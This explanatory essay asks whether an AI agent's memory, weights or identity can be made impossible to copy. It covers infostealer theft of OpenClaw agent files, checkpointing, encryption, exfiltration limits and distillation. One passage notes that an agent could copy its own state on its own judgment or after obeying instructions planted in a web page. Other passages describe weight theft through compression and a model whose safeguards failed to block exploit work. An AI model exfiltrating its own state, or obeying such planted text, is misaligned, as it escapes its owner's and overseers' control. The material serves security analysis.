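# Can an AI agent's memory or identity be made impossible to copy?

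## What an agent's state consists of, and what "cannot be copied" can mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks the next action.

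An agent's *state* is everything required to resume it where it stopped. It includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the configuration, the persistent memory (what the agent stores between sessions), the working context (the text the model is currently processing) and the credentials (passwords, tokens and keys for outside services). All of this is digital information, which a computer can copy by reading it, without changing the original. Engineers and physicists have found ways to make exceptions for parts of the state, but each works against some people and fails against others.

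### The OpenClaw theft

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had stolen the files of someone's OpenClaw agent. The malware was an infostealer, a program that searches an infected computer for passwords and other valuable data and sends them to a criminal. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine and sends its questions to a model such as Claude or Gemini. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), it has full access to that machine and connects to the owner's email and financial platforms. The OECD's register of AI incidents lists the case as *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), dated 16 February.

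The malware doesn't seem to have targeted OpenClaw specifically. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer in circulation since late 2018. Its file-grabbing routine took any file whose extension or directory name suggested sensitive data, and OpenClaw's directory matched.

One of the files, openclaw.json, held the victim's email address, the location of the agent's workspace and a gateway token. The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that receives messages for the agent, and the token is a long random string that works like a password. A thief who has the token can pose as the owner's client, and can connect to the agent on the victim's machine from outside, but only if the victim has left the network port open. Many owners left it open. The firm SecurityScorecard counted hundreds of thousands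 of exposed OpenClaw instances, according to The Hacker News.

Hudson Rock thought the loss of device.json was perhaps the most severe, because that file contained a key pair. A key pair is two long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the *secret key* (also called the private key) and gives the *public key* to anyone who wants it. The owner uses the secret key to compute a *digital signature* on a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the secret key. Keys are also used for *encryption*, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. OpenClaw uses the key pair in device.json to recognize a paired device. A thief with the secret key can sign as the victim's device, and a service that has only the signature to check cannot tell the thief from the owner. Hudson Rock thought this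 might be enough to get past device checks and into encrypted logs or linked cloud services.

The malware also took the agent's instruction and memory files, along with soul.md, which sets its persona and limits. These files don't give a thief access to any accounts, but Hudson Rock expected them to contain daily logs, private messages and calendar entries, so a thief would first use them to learn about the owner's life. They also distinguish this agent from every other OpenClaw installation, and a thief who loads them into a new one gets an assistant with the same manner and memories.

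All this is what a thief could do. Hudson Rock described one infected machine and reported no later use of the files. But its forecast that malware authors would soon write dedicated modules for agents has held up well. By August 2026 a stealer called Kynx had such a module, aimed in several cases at the local databases where AI coding tools store their sessions, according to Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data*. In October Symantec found that new versions of another stealer, Aoki, collected keys and session files belonging to Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, as Coker (2026) reported in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*. The security firm Gen Digital detected infostealers of all kinds on the machines of more than 3.3 million of its users in the first half of 2026, but did not say how many of those machines had an agent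 on them.

### The parts of the state, and where they are

Most agents use a model rented from a provider. The owner's software sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, so the agent's state is split between the owner's machines and the provider's.

- The weights are by far the largest part. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. With a rented model the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the agent's owner never holds them.
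- The configuration names the model to call, the tools to offer it and the jobs to run on a schedule. It is usually a few kilobytes of text on the owner's machine.
- The persistent memory is small too. By default OpenClaw feeds the model at most 20,000 characters from any one of its startup files and 60,000 from all of them together, according to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*. Older daily logs sit beside them for the agent to search. The example files in Anthropic's *Memory tool* are 1.5 and 2 kilobytes. In both these systems the memory sits on the customer's side. Anthropic also offers to host it, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promises developers that they can export the files.
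- The working context can reach 1,048,576 tokens (word fragments) in Kimi K3, by the figures in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, or about four megabytes of English. It exists in two forms. The transcript is text, and OpenClaw keeps it on the owner's machine. From that text the model computes large arrays of numbers called key-value tensors, which the provider may hold for a while to save repeating the work. OpenAI stores them encrypted on individual machines, for a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its recent models.
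- The credentials are the smallest part, from a few dozen characters to a couple of thousand each. In August 2026 *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent systems, described OpenClaw as keeping them in plain text on the owner's disk. Current versions write new logins to a database, which is still a file on the same disk. The accounts that the credentials open are elsewhere, so the service that issued a credential can cancel it.

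The startup files that give an OpenClaw agent its character total sixty kilobytes, about 26 million times smaller than the weights of a large model. A company might notice a terabyte of weights leaving its network, but the startup files are small enough to email. A thief who has them doesn't need to steal the weights, because any paying customer can send the same text to the same model. Nor does the thief need the provider's key-value tensors, because the provider will recompute them from a stolen transcript for its usual fee.

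A thief does not need every part of an agent's state. Pirch and colleagues separate persistent state, such as personality files, credentials and permissions, from ephemeral state, such as session history and tool outputs, which the agent can lose and still operate. A *clone* (a second working instance made from copied state) may lack the record of a recent conversation and still be recognizably the same assistant.

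### Software that expects copying

Infostealers copy agents without permission, but developers have also put a good deal of effort into making authorized copying easy. OpenClaw's *Migration guide* tells owners who are changing computers to copy two directories, which together contain the configuration, keys and tokens, conversation history, WhatsApp and Telegram logins, and memory. It warns that copying openclaw.json alone is not enough, and its final checklist includes confirming that the chat channels still work without being paired again. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* also recommends backing up the memory files to a private online repository, which puts another copy on another company's servers.

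In 2025, the agent company Letta published a file format that packages an agent's system prompts, editable memory, tool code and model settings so that users can re-create "the exact same agent" on a different server (Letta, *Agent File*, 2025). *Allen* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which all agents run the same code and differ only in a state record, which holds everything needed to replicate or restore each agent perfectly. State can also be moved between rival products. Nous Research's guide *Migrate from OpenClaw* lists the persona file as a direct copy into the company's own agent, Hermes, though users have to ask separately for their API keys to be transferred.

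These features rely on a few operations on saved state. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the state at one moment. A *rollback* restarts the system from an older snapshot. A *fork* creates two histories that diverge from the same earlier state. *Planarian* (2026) supplies all three so that an agent can recover from a mistake or try several approaches side by side. Software compares *hashes* to confirm that a restored snapshot matches the original. A hash is a short number computed from a file in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. Equal hashes show that two files are identical, but not how many other copies exist.

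Copying an agent's state has limits. The runtime described in *L3M* (2026) can rewind an agent to an earlier turn and restore the files it changed, but it cannot undo a web request that has already been sent. Some credentials also go stale. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that restoring old channel state can put WhatsApp's credentials out of sync, because they ratchet forward with use. A login may therefore fail even when the credential file was copied exactly.

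A copy may also lack the original's authority. When L3M forks an agent, the new agent inherits the transcript and persona but never gets wider permissions than the source had. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) makes this a principle, holding that two copies can have identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, but only one is the authorized successor. On this view, an agent can be easy to copy and still be unique in its authority, which matters to everyone who deals with it.

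### Four properties

"Cannot be copied" can refer to at least four different properties, and speakers and listeners often have different ones in mind.

State is *non-exportable* if it cannot be used outside a stated boundary, such as a chip, a protected program or a building. The usual method is *sealing*, which means encrypting data so that only certain software on a certain chip can decrypt it. A sealed file can be copied to another computer but not decrypted there. On the original machine, however, the operator may be able to start the program twice, and both instances would then open the same sealed file and run.

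Something is *unclonable* if nobody holding one working instance can produce two that both work. This doesn't prevent it from being moved. For example, a quantum token is a physical object whose state the laws of physics forbid anyone to duplicate, but its holder can give it to someone else, like a banknote.

An agent is *single-instance* if at most one instance is accepted as active at any time. Its data may be copied anywhere, as long as outside services such as a registry, a bank or a mail server accept only one instance at a time. The property therefore depends as much on those services as on the agent.

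*Exclusive control* means that no party except the stated holder has a secret or can direct its use. The definition includes directing use because an owner whose secret key never leaves its chip can still sell signatures over the network, which lets the buyer act under the owner's name without having the key.

| Situation | Non-exportable | Unclonable | Single-instance | Exclusive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
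| The operator opens sealed state twice on its own machine | yes | no | no | depends |
| A quantum token passes to a new holder | no | yes | depends | depends |
| A thief copies the files, but services accept only one holder | no | no | yes | no |
| The owner of a key fixed in one chip rents out its use | yes | yes | no | no |
| An owner runs two agents from a private backup | no | no | no | yes |

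None of the properties implies another, because for any two of them, in either order, some row has the first without the second. The uncertain entries depend on facts that the situation doesn't specify. Two instances running from sealed state might both obey the rightful holder, or the operator might be controlling one of them. The issuer of a quantum token may have made a second one like it at the outset, which physics allows, and the new holder may be taking orders from someone else.

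The case in the last row is probably the most common. An owner who keeps a backup, shows it to nobody and runs it on two laptops has exclusive control and none of the other three properties. That is enough for most people, unless someone else has to rely on there being only one agent, such as a business partner who has extended the agent credit.

### Against whom

These properties mean little without a specified adversary. For example, rented weights are non-exportable for the provider's customers if the provider's security holds, but the provider itself can make as many copies as it can store.

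The adversary in the OpenClaw case is the outside thief, who can gain the same file access as the owner. By default, OpenClaw creates its memory files with permissions that let only the owner's account read them, but malware the owner launches by accident ordinarily runs under that same account. Encrypting a backup stops a thief who finds it, provided the key is stored elsewhere, but does little against a program running on the machine while the agent has its files open.

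The user is whoever gives the agent its tasks. The user of a personal assistant normally owns its state and has the right to copy it. A company's customer-service agent, however, serves strangers who never see its files but can keep asking it questions.

The machine operator controls the computer on which the agent runs. In a home installation, this is again the user. In a data center, it is a cloud company, whose staff can ordinarily read a program's memory, take a snapshot of its disk and restore last week's version without the program being able to detect it. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature designed to isolate a program and its memory from the machine's operator. The model provider has similar access to the text that an agent sends it. OpenClaw's maintainers say that the state is local by default but that the provider receives the messages.

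Any guarantee based on hardware depends on trusting the chip maker. Even if a secret key never leaves the chip, the owner has to trust that the maker kept no record of it and built in no back door. Few owners can check this, and most assume the maker is honest without saying so.

Security researchers often assume a weaker attacker than any of these. Pirch and colleagues consider one who can reach the agent only through its message channels or through the websites, files and add-ons it consumes. They explicitly rule out direct access to the host, its files or its physical memory. Several protections in the four agents they tested failed even against this weaker attacker. The February theft falls outside their model because the Vidar malware was already on the machine reading files, so a defense could pass every test in the study and still not stop it.

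The agent itself may also make the copy, either because its own reasoning led it to or because someone planted instructions in a web page it read. OpenClaw's workspace directory is only a default location, and unless the owner turns on sandboxing, the agent's tools can reach other files on the host, which may include the credentials. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for such agents, stores credentials where the agent has no direct access to them. This keeps the agent from exporting them but doesn't protect them from whoever runs the computer. Memory can't be stored this way because the agent has to read it to work, so any barrier against copying by the agent has to be between the agent and the outside world.

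## Why software alone cannot stop its state from being copied

Software can limit what an agent sends to the outside world, but the machine's operator controls that software too. Against the operator, a program cannot prevent its own copying. The argument rests on three premises:

1. A program's state at any moment is a finite string of bits.
2. Whoever runs the machine can read and write those bits.
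3. The same bits on an equivalent machine continue in the same way.

If all three hold, the operator can create a second working instance by reading the string, writing it to another machine and starting that machine.

Adding a defense to the program doesn't help, because the defense is copied with the rest of the state. Call the state s and the next input x, where x covers everything that arrives from outside, including messages, clock readings and random numbers from the hardware. The machine applies a fixed rule F, and F(s, x) gives the next state and any output. Two machines with the same s and x therefore compute the same result. Any test the program runs to detect whether it is a copy can use only s and x. Both instances have the same s, and the operator supplies x, so the operator can make the test give the same answer in both by giving them the same x.

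If a bank signs a message stating that another instance has taken over the account, a program that checks signatures can recognize the message as genuine. The operator can't forge such a message, but can withhold it or edit the program to ignore it. The bank can still refuse to deal with the old instance, and this works because the bank enforces the refusal on its own machines.

The two instances will soon diverge because they will receive different messages and different random numbers. Premise 3 allows this, since cloning requires only that both instances work, and they still do.

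Premise 1 holds for any digital computer, since its registers, memory and disks have a fixed number of bits. When an agent runs on a rented model, the model's operator and the operator of the rest of the agent can each copy their own part of the string. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, distinguishes copies by how much they include: the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the agent's entire conversation so far.

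Premise 2 is the only one of the three that anyone has broken, and both ways of breaking it require special hardware. A shielded chip keeps part of the string from the operator, and the laws of physics make it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state.

### Snapshots and checkpoints

Cloud companies rely on premises 2 and 3 every day. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, so the operator can save all of it to a file. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a service that starts a customer's program once, takes a snapshot, and launches later machines from that snapshot. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the snapshot captures the memory of all running processes, the disk and the open network connections. A machine launched from it continues from the moment of the snapshot, though it may have to reconnect to the network.

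These copies are exact enough to cause problems. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, explains that clones have the same memory and even the same CPU registers, the small storage cells inside the processor. Many databases label each record with a long random number, on the assumption that no two machines will ever generate the same one. Two clones can generate the same number if their random-number generators resume from the same position. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes a second problem, that the saved memory may contain cryptographic secrets.

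AWS advises customers to generate identifiers and secrets only after each new machine has started, and it lets them supply code, called a hook, that AWS runs at that moment. The software in the clone therefore depends on AWS to signal that it is on a new machine. An operator who wanted to conceal the cloning could leave the hook out.

Engineers can also save the state of a single running program instead of a whole virtual machine, a technique called checkpointing. Agents that go back and try another approach need frequent checkpoints of both their files and their running processes. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data change between one step and the next, and its system saves only those changes. Saving a checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds and adds no noticeable delay, because it happens while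 the agent waits for the language model to answer. Restoring one takes about 2 milliseconds. The system can also start up to 64 copies from one saved state, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy. Developers want this speed for training, where many copies of an agent attempt the same task from the same starting point.

Dong and colleagues' agents call a language model over the network, so their checkpoints don't include the weights. The model itself runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which until recently were hard to checkpoint. *CRIU* (2024) reports that every attempt to checkpoint a GPU program with the standard Linux tool, also called CRIU, failed. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues solved this in *CRIUgpu* (2025) by using new functions in the GPU makers' drivers. On Nvidia hardware, their software first blocks new work for the GPU and waits for current work to finish. It then moves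 the GPU's memory into the computer's main memory, and CRIU saves everything together. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the middle of training on one H100, a data-center GPU, with 54 GB of GPU memory in use. Saving took 77 seconds and restoring took 39.

The second machine must be equivalent to the first, which can be a strict condition for running processes. In the CRIU tests, a program compiled for one family of processors could sometimes restart only on the same family. A checkpoint from a server with four A100 GPUs won't restart on a server with eight, or on four GPUs of another type. But an operator can meet the condition by buying the same model of server. Copying an agent rarely requires this kind of checkpoint, because saved weights and memory files load on many different machines.

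### Obfuscation, license checks and hosting

*Obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand how. Ideally, the new program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything one can efficiently work out from its code, one could also work out by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no method can achieve this for every program. It constructed programs that, roughly speaking, each reveal a hidden property when given a working version of themselves as input. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed it to itself and learn the property, but someone who can only submit inputs has no working version to submit.

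Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample is contrived, and their proof does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation that may still be useful. They also constructed signature schemes in which anyone can extract the secret key from any program that signs with it. No general method can therefore hide a key inside code, although this result does not show that the signature schemes in ordinary use are vulnerable.

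Even perfect obfuscation would not prevent copying. The first requirement in Barak and colleagues' definition is that the obfuscated program compute the same function as the original, and a copy of the file computes that function too. A thief who can't read an obfuscated agent's instructions might still be able to run two copies of it.

With a license check, a program runs only if it finds proof of permission, such as a serial number, a USB key or a reply from the vendor's server. An operator who can write to memory can defeat the check by changing the instruction that acts on the result. The operator can also leave the program unchanged and simulate whatever it looks for, since a virtual machine reports any serial number its operator chooses. Encrypting the program on disk protects it only until it runs. Tygar and Yee, who designed a secure coprocessor system called Dyad, pointed out that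 the user's machine must have the decrypted program in its memory to run it. They considered copy protection insoluble on traditional hardware.

A check is harder to remove if the vendor's server does part of the program's work instead of just answering yes or no, because a copied program then lacks something it needs. A hosted service keeps the whole program on the vendor's machines. Customers receive only the model's answers, which they can use to imitate it but which don't contain its weights. The vendor can still copy the model, and so can an intruder who gains the same access.

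In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) tried to build the agent's identity into its weights. The agent is a tiny neural network, and a fixed formula computes its 416 weights from a 32-byte secret key. Suzuki registered a hash of the weights on Solana, a public ledger maintained by many computers. At every step, the agent must submit a proof that it used the registered weights. The ledger rejected a network with substituted weights, and the genuine agent ran for 2.36 days without a rejection.

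The scheme protects against an impostor with different weights, but someone who copies the key can compute all 1,664 bytes of weights from it, so a thief now needs to copy about fifty times less data. In Suzuki's control experiment, networks with different keys drifted apart when they received the same inputs, while two with the same key stayed identical at every step. Suzuki lists theft of the key and compromise of the host computer as accepted risks, and the design has no way to replace a stolen key.

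### Computing on encrypted or divided state

*Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A customer encrypts a prompt and sends it to a server. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, and the customer decrypts the result with a secret key that never leaves the customer's machine.

Small language models can now run on encrypted data, but slowly. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on a single H100 GPU. One pass over an input of 128 tokens took 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. Without encryption, a pass like this takes a small fraction of a second. *TurboFHE* (2026), a framework for spreading such work over several GPUs, sped up a different implementation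 of the same model by 5.6 to 6.3 times using eight GPUs.

The operator of the server can't read an agent's encrypted state but can copy it, because encrypted data is still a string of bits. The server also has everything it needs to compute with that data. The operator could therefore fork the agent without decrypting anything, by saving its encrypted state, running it forward with one encrypted message, then restoring the saved state and running it forward with a different one.

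The operator cannot read what either branch produces. FHE therefore makes the state non-exportable with respect to the server. But the holder of the secret key can clone the agent freely, and the key is a short string of bits on a machine with its own operator. An agent that acts in the world also has to produce readable output at some point. For example, somebody has to decrypt its email before the recipient can read it. Fan and colleagues also encrypt only the customer's prompt and what the model computes from it, leaving the model's weights unencrypted on the server.

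*Secret sharing* divides the state among several parties so that none of them can read it alone. To split the four bits 1011 between two servers, we can give the first a random string, such as 0110. The second gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the other two strings differ. Either share alone is random bits, but anyone with both can recover the original. The servers can even run a program on their shares without combining them, which is called *secure multi-party computation*. Fan and colleagues cite a system called PUMA that extended this technique to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They also describe its drawbacks, which are that the parties must communicate constantly and that it assumes they don't collude.

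Dividing the state between two servers achieves very little if one company runs both. Using independent companies in different countries would be a real improvement, since a thief or a dishonest employee would have to succeed twice. But if the companies cooperate, they can copy the state and may leave no evidence. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) proposes a way to identify participants who leak their shares, but only in groups too small to reconstruct the secret. A larger group can reconstruct the secret and pass it on without being traced. Whoever divided the state also had all of it beforehand.

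### What Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved

Oded Goldreich gave the first precise theory of software protection in 1987. Rafail Ostrovsky improved on it two years later, and they combined their results in a joint paper. Ostrovsky's *An Efficient Software Protection Scheme* starts from the conclusion reached above, that software running on any general-purpose computer "can always be duplicated". A vendor could sell each program sealed inside its own computer, but customers would then have to buy a new machine for every task. Ostrovsky therefore looked for the least hardware that has to be shielded.

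The answer was one chip with a fixed number of registers. The theory assumes that a pirate can neither look inside this chip nor alter it, but can read and change all other memory. The chip contains a secret key, and the vendor encrypts the program so that only that key can decrypt it. The chip fetches an encrypted instruction, decrypts it, carries it out, and writes any results back to memory in encrypted form.

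Encryption doesn't hide which memory addresses the chip uses, or in what order. If the chip keeps returning to the same twenty addresses, the program is probably in a loop, and patterns like this reveal part of its structure. Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1995), in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, call a machine *oblivious* if its sequence of addresses looks the same for any two inputs with the same running time. The crude way to achieve this is to read and rewrite all of memory at every step, so with a million memory cells, each step would take a million accesses.

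Ostrovsky found a method with a much smaller slowdown, which grows only as a power of the logarithm of the memory size. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so if the power were three, each step would take about 8,000 accesses, ignoring constant factors. Goldreich had conjectured that a slowdown this small was impossible. The joint paper also proves that the slowdown must be at least logarithmic, which in this example is about 20.

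When both the addresses and the contents of memory are hidden, the pirate learns only the program's inputs, outputs and running time. Barak and colleagues later showed that software alone cannot provide this protection, which they called a virtual black box. Hiding this information keeps the program secret, but the chip is what prevents duplication. A pirate can copy the encrypted memory many times, but each copy needs a chip with the right key to run, and the vendor supplied only one. The secrecy proof doesn't show that anyone can build a tamper-resistant chip, or that the vendor didn't make a second one with the same key.

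In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum criticized the shielded processor as too complicated to trust. The processor uses its secret key at every step, so the scheme fails if an attacker can learn the bits it handles, for example by measuring its power consumption. The researchers wanted programs that could run only once, and agreed that this was impossible in software alone because a user can copy any software and run it again.

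Their solution was a much simpler device, which stores two keys and gives out only one. Each bit of the user's input has its own device. The user enters a 0 or a 1, and the device returns the matching key and sets an internal bit that makes it refuse all later requests. The program itself is an ordinary file, scrambled so that evaluating it requires the keys that match the input. With the keys for one input, the user can compute one answer. Copying the file doesn't help, because the devices won't supply the keys for a second input. The hardware only has to guarantee that nobody can reset the internal bit and that the key it didn't give out doesn't leak. Such a program is much simpler than an agent that runs for months, but it shows how little hardware can be enough to stop a program from being run on a second input. The processors with shielded memory now on sale are much more complicated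 than these devices.

### Size as a defense

A thief who breaks in over a network also has to get the data out, which takes time. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so moving it takes about 2.2 hours at a billion bits per second (1 Gbit/s) and about 93 days at a million (1 Mbit/s).

| What the thief takes | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 200 kB of memory files | 1.6 milliseconds | 1.6 seconds |
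| A 32-byte secret key | 0.26 microseconds | 0.26 milliseconds |

A provider can use this by limiting how much data leaves its data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever the method. The limit must leave room for customers' answers, but text compresses better than weights do, so a provider that compresses its answers can set a lower limit. The paper also suggests confining the most capable model to very short replies, which a weaker model would expand into full text.

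The weights are easier to steal than their stored size suggests, because they can be compressed. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) found considerable redundancy in current weight formats, which software can remove without changing the model's results. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief who accepts small losses in quality could shrink the weights much further. Limits on outgoing traffic also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, or an operator from starting a second instance in the same building.

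Cryptographers have also made secret keys large on purpose. In the *bounded retrieval model*, they assume an intruder can run any program on the victim's machine but can send out only a limited number of bits, so they make the key much bigger than that limit. Encryption with such a key is called *big-key encryption*.

Suppose the key is 100 GB long and an intruder has sent out half of it. To encrypt a message, the owner's software picks 512 random bits of the key and mixes them into a short working key. The intruder will know about 256 of those bits and has to guess the rest, which leaves roughly 2^256 possibilities, far too many to try. An intruder who sends out a well-chosen summary of the key may do better than one who sends raw bits, and a real scheme has to allow for that. The burden on the owner is mostly disk space, since each message requires only a few hundred bits of the key. *Adaptively-Secure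 Big-Key Identity-Based Encryption* (Champion, Waters and Wu, 2025) studies a version of this idea for systems in which a name or an email address serves as the public key.

A big key is hard to steal, but it does less to protect a small file encrypted with it. Suppose an owner encrypts 200 kB of agent memory under a 100 GB key. As with any encrypted file, an intruder on the machine can wait until the agent opens it, then send out the readable text in 1.6 seconds without copying the key. Padding the memory files with a terabyte of junk also fails, because the intruder doesn't have to copy the junk.

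## Copying an agent through what it says and does

A limit on outgoing data has to let the agent's answers through, and those answers depend on its weights and memory. Someone who collects enough answers can learn about both without reading any stored files. This can produce a *functional copy*, a system that behaves like the original but was built only from the original's outputs.

### Programs that their answers give away

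Suppose a program multiplies its input by one secret number and adds another. Anyone who can run it can copy it by entering 0, which returns the second number, and then 1, which returns the sum of the two. But running a program that checks a 20-character password reveals almost nothing, because each wrong guess rules out only one of an enormous number of possible passwords.

A program is *learnable* if someone who can only choose inputs and see outputs can efficiently construct another program that does the same thing. "Efficiently" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The learner may know what kind of program it is, such as "multiply and add", and only has to find out which one.

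No protection can stop people from copying a learnable program, meaning one whose function can be reconstructed from its outputs on chosen inputs. Aaronson (2011) made this argument in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, which asks whether a vendor could sell software as a quantum state that customers can run but not duplicate. Customers must be able to run the program on inputs they choose, or they would have no reason to buy it. A dishonest customer can therefore collect the outputs needed to reconstruct the function as an ordinary program, then copy that program freely.

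The argument doesn't depend on how the vendor protected the program, so it applies equally to a sealed chip or an encrypted file. It needs one extra step for a program stored as a quantum state, because reading an answer from the state can damage it. Aaronson showed that if the program is almost certain to give the right answer, each run does almost no damage, so the customer can keep running it. The learned program may be wrong on a small fraction of inputs, and then the pirated copies are wrong about equally often.

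A program is also learnable whenever there are few candidates for what it could be. Any two candidates differ on some input, so 99 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one program from a hundred. So if an agent uses one of a hundred published persona files and answers consistently, questioning it can reveal which one.

The customer needs enough queries to make a copy, however, and a company that hosts its program can count them and close the account. Even some unlearnable programs are impossible to protect, for other reasons.

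### Whether language models are learnable

Language models don't obviously belong with either the multiplier or the password checker. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) starts from a pattern that researchers have observed in these models. The pattern concerns a table with a row for each text the model might have read so far and a column for each possible continuation. Each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that continuation after that text. In modern models, every row seems to be roughly a weighted mix of a limited set of basic rows. If 1,000 basic rows are enough, someone who knows them needs only about 1,000 well-chosen entries from a new row to work out the rest of it.

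Golowich and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this structure by querying its log probabilities. Being able to choose the queries matters. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) covers a simpler class that includes hidden Markov models, an older kind of statistical text generator. Hidden Markov models are computationally hard to learn from random samples, but a learner can avoid this difficulty by supplying the beginning of a text and seeing how the model continues it.

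These theorems describe how the work grows with the size of the model, so an "efficient" method can still need more queries than anyone would pay for. But they make it hard to believe that a large language model is unlearnable in the way a password checker is.

### Distillation

Developers copy a model's abilities by *distillation*. They send many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and train their own model, the student, to produce similar answers.

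Students learn much more if they can see the teacher's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters on written reasoning from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the student scored 0.76% before training and 3.43% after training on questions and final answers alone. With reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT, it scored between 51.75% and 54.78%. Reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the student scored between 12.09% and 16.33% with it and 11.25% with answers alone. The starting score below 1% on GSM8K suggests that the untrained student often failed to present its answers in the expected form, so part of the gain there may come from learning the format.

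Many providers now show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. This makes copying harder, but student models in the same experiments still learned something from the summaries.

Answers can also carry information that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher to be obsessed with a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned the animal. Cloud and colleagues explained this *subliminal learning* by the fact that both models began with the same weights, so imitating any output of the teacher made the student more like the teacher. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Tracing Subliminal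 Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. If it is that general, a provider can't rule out leaks by reading its model's answers, though a preference for an animal is far less information than a memory file contains.

### The dispute over Chinese models

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. The companies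 reportedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies inferred from the scale of these campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved their models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs. Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed.

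China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day that the accusation had no basis in evidence or law. According to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models.

Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a report that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two unnamed people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters itself judged that distillation is widespread and legal, and that it can preserve selected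 skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

Kimi K3 provides some evidence of the limits of copying a model through its answers. The British and American government institutes that test AI models found it far behind the leading US models at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on another's answers might well do worst where its maker collected the fewest of them, but less computing power could also explain the gap. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to block the exploit work, so it did not learn from Claude to refuse such requests.

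The US agencies advised providers to look for signs of distillation, such as accounts that run day and night, and to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarizes the options, which include limiting the depth of reasoning and silently switching the customer to a weaker model. An honest customer who was wrongly suspected would unknowingly pay full price for worse answers.

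### Getting an agent to disclose its memory

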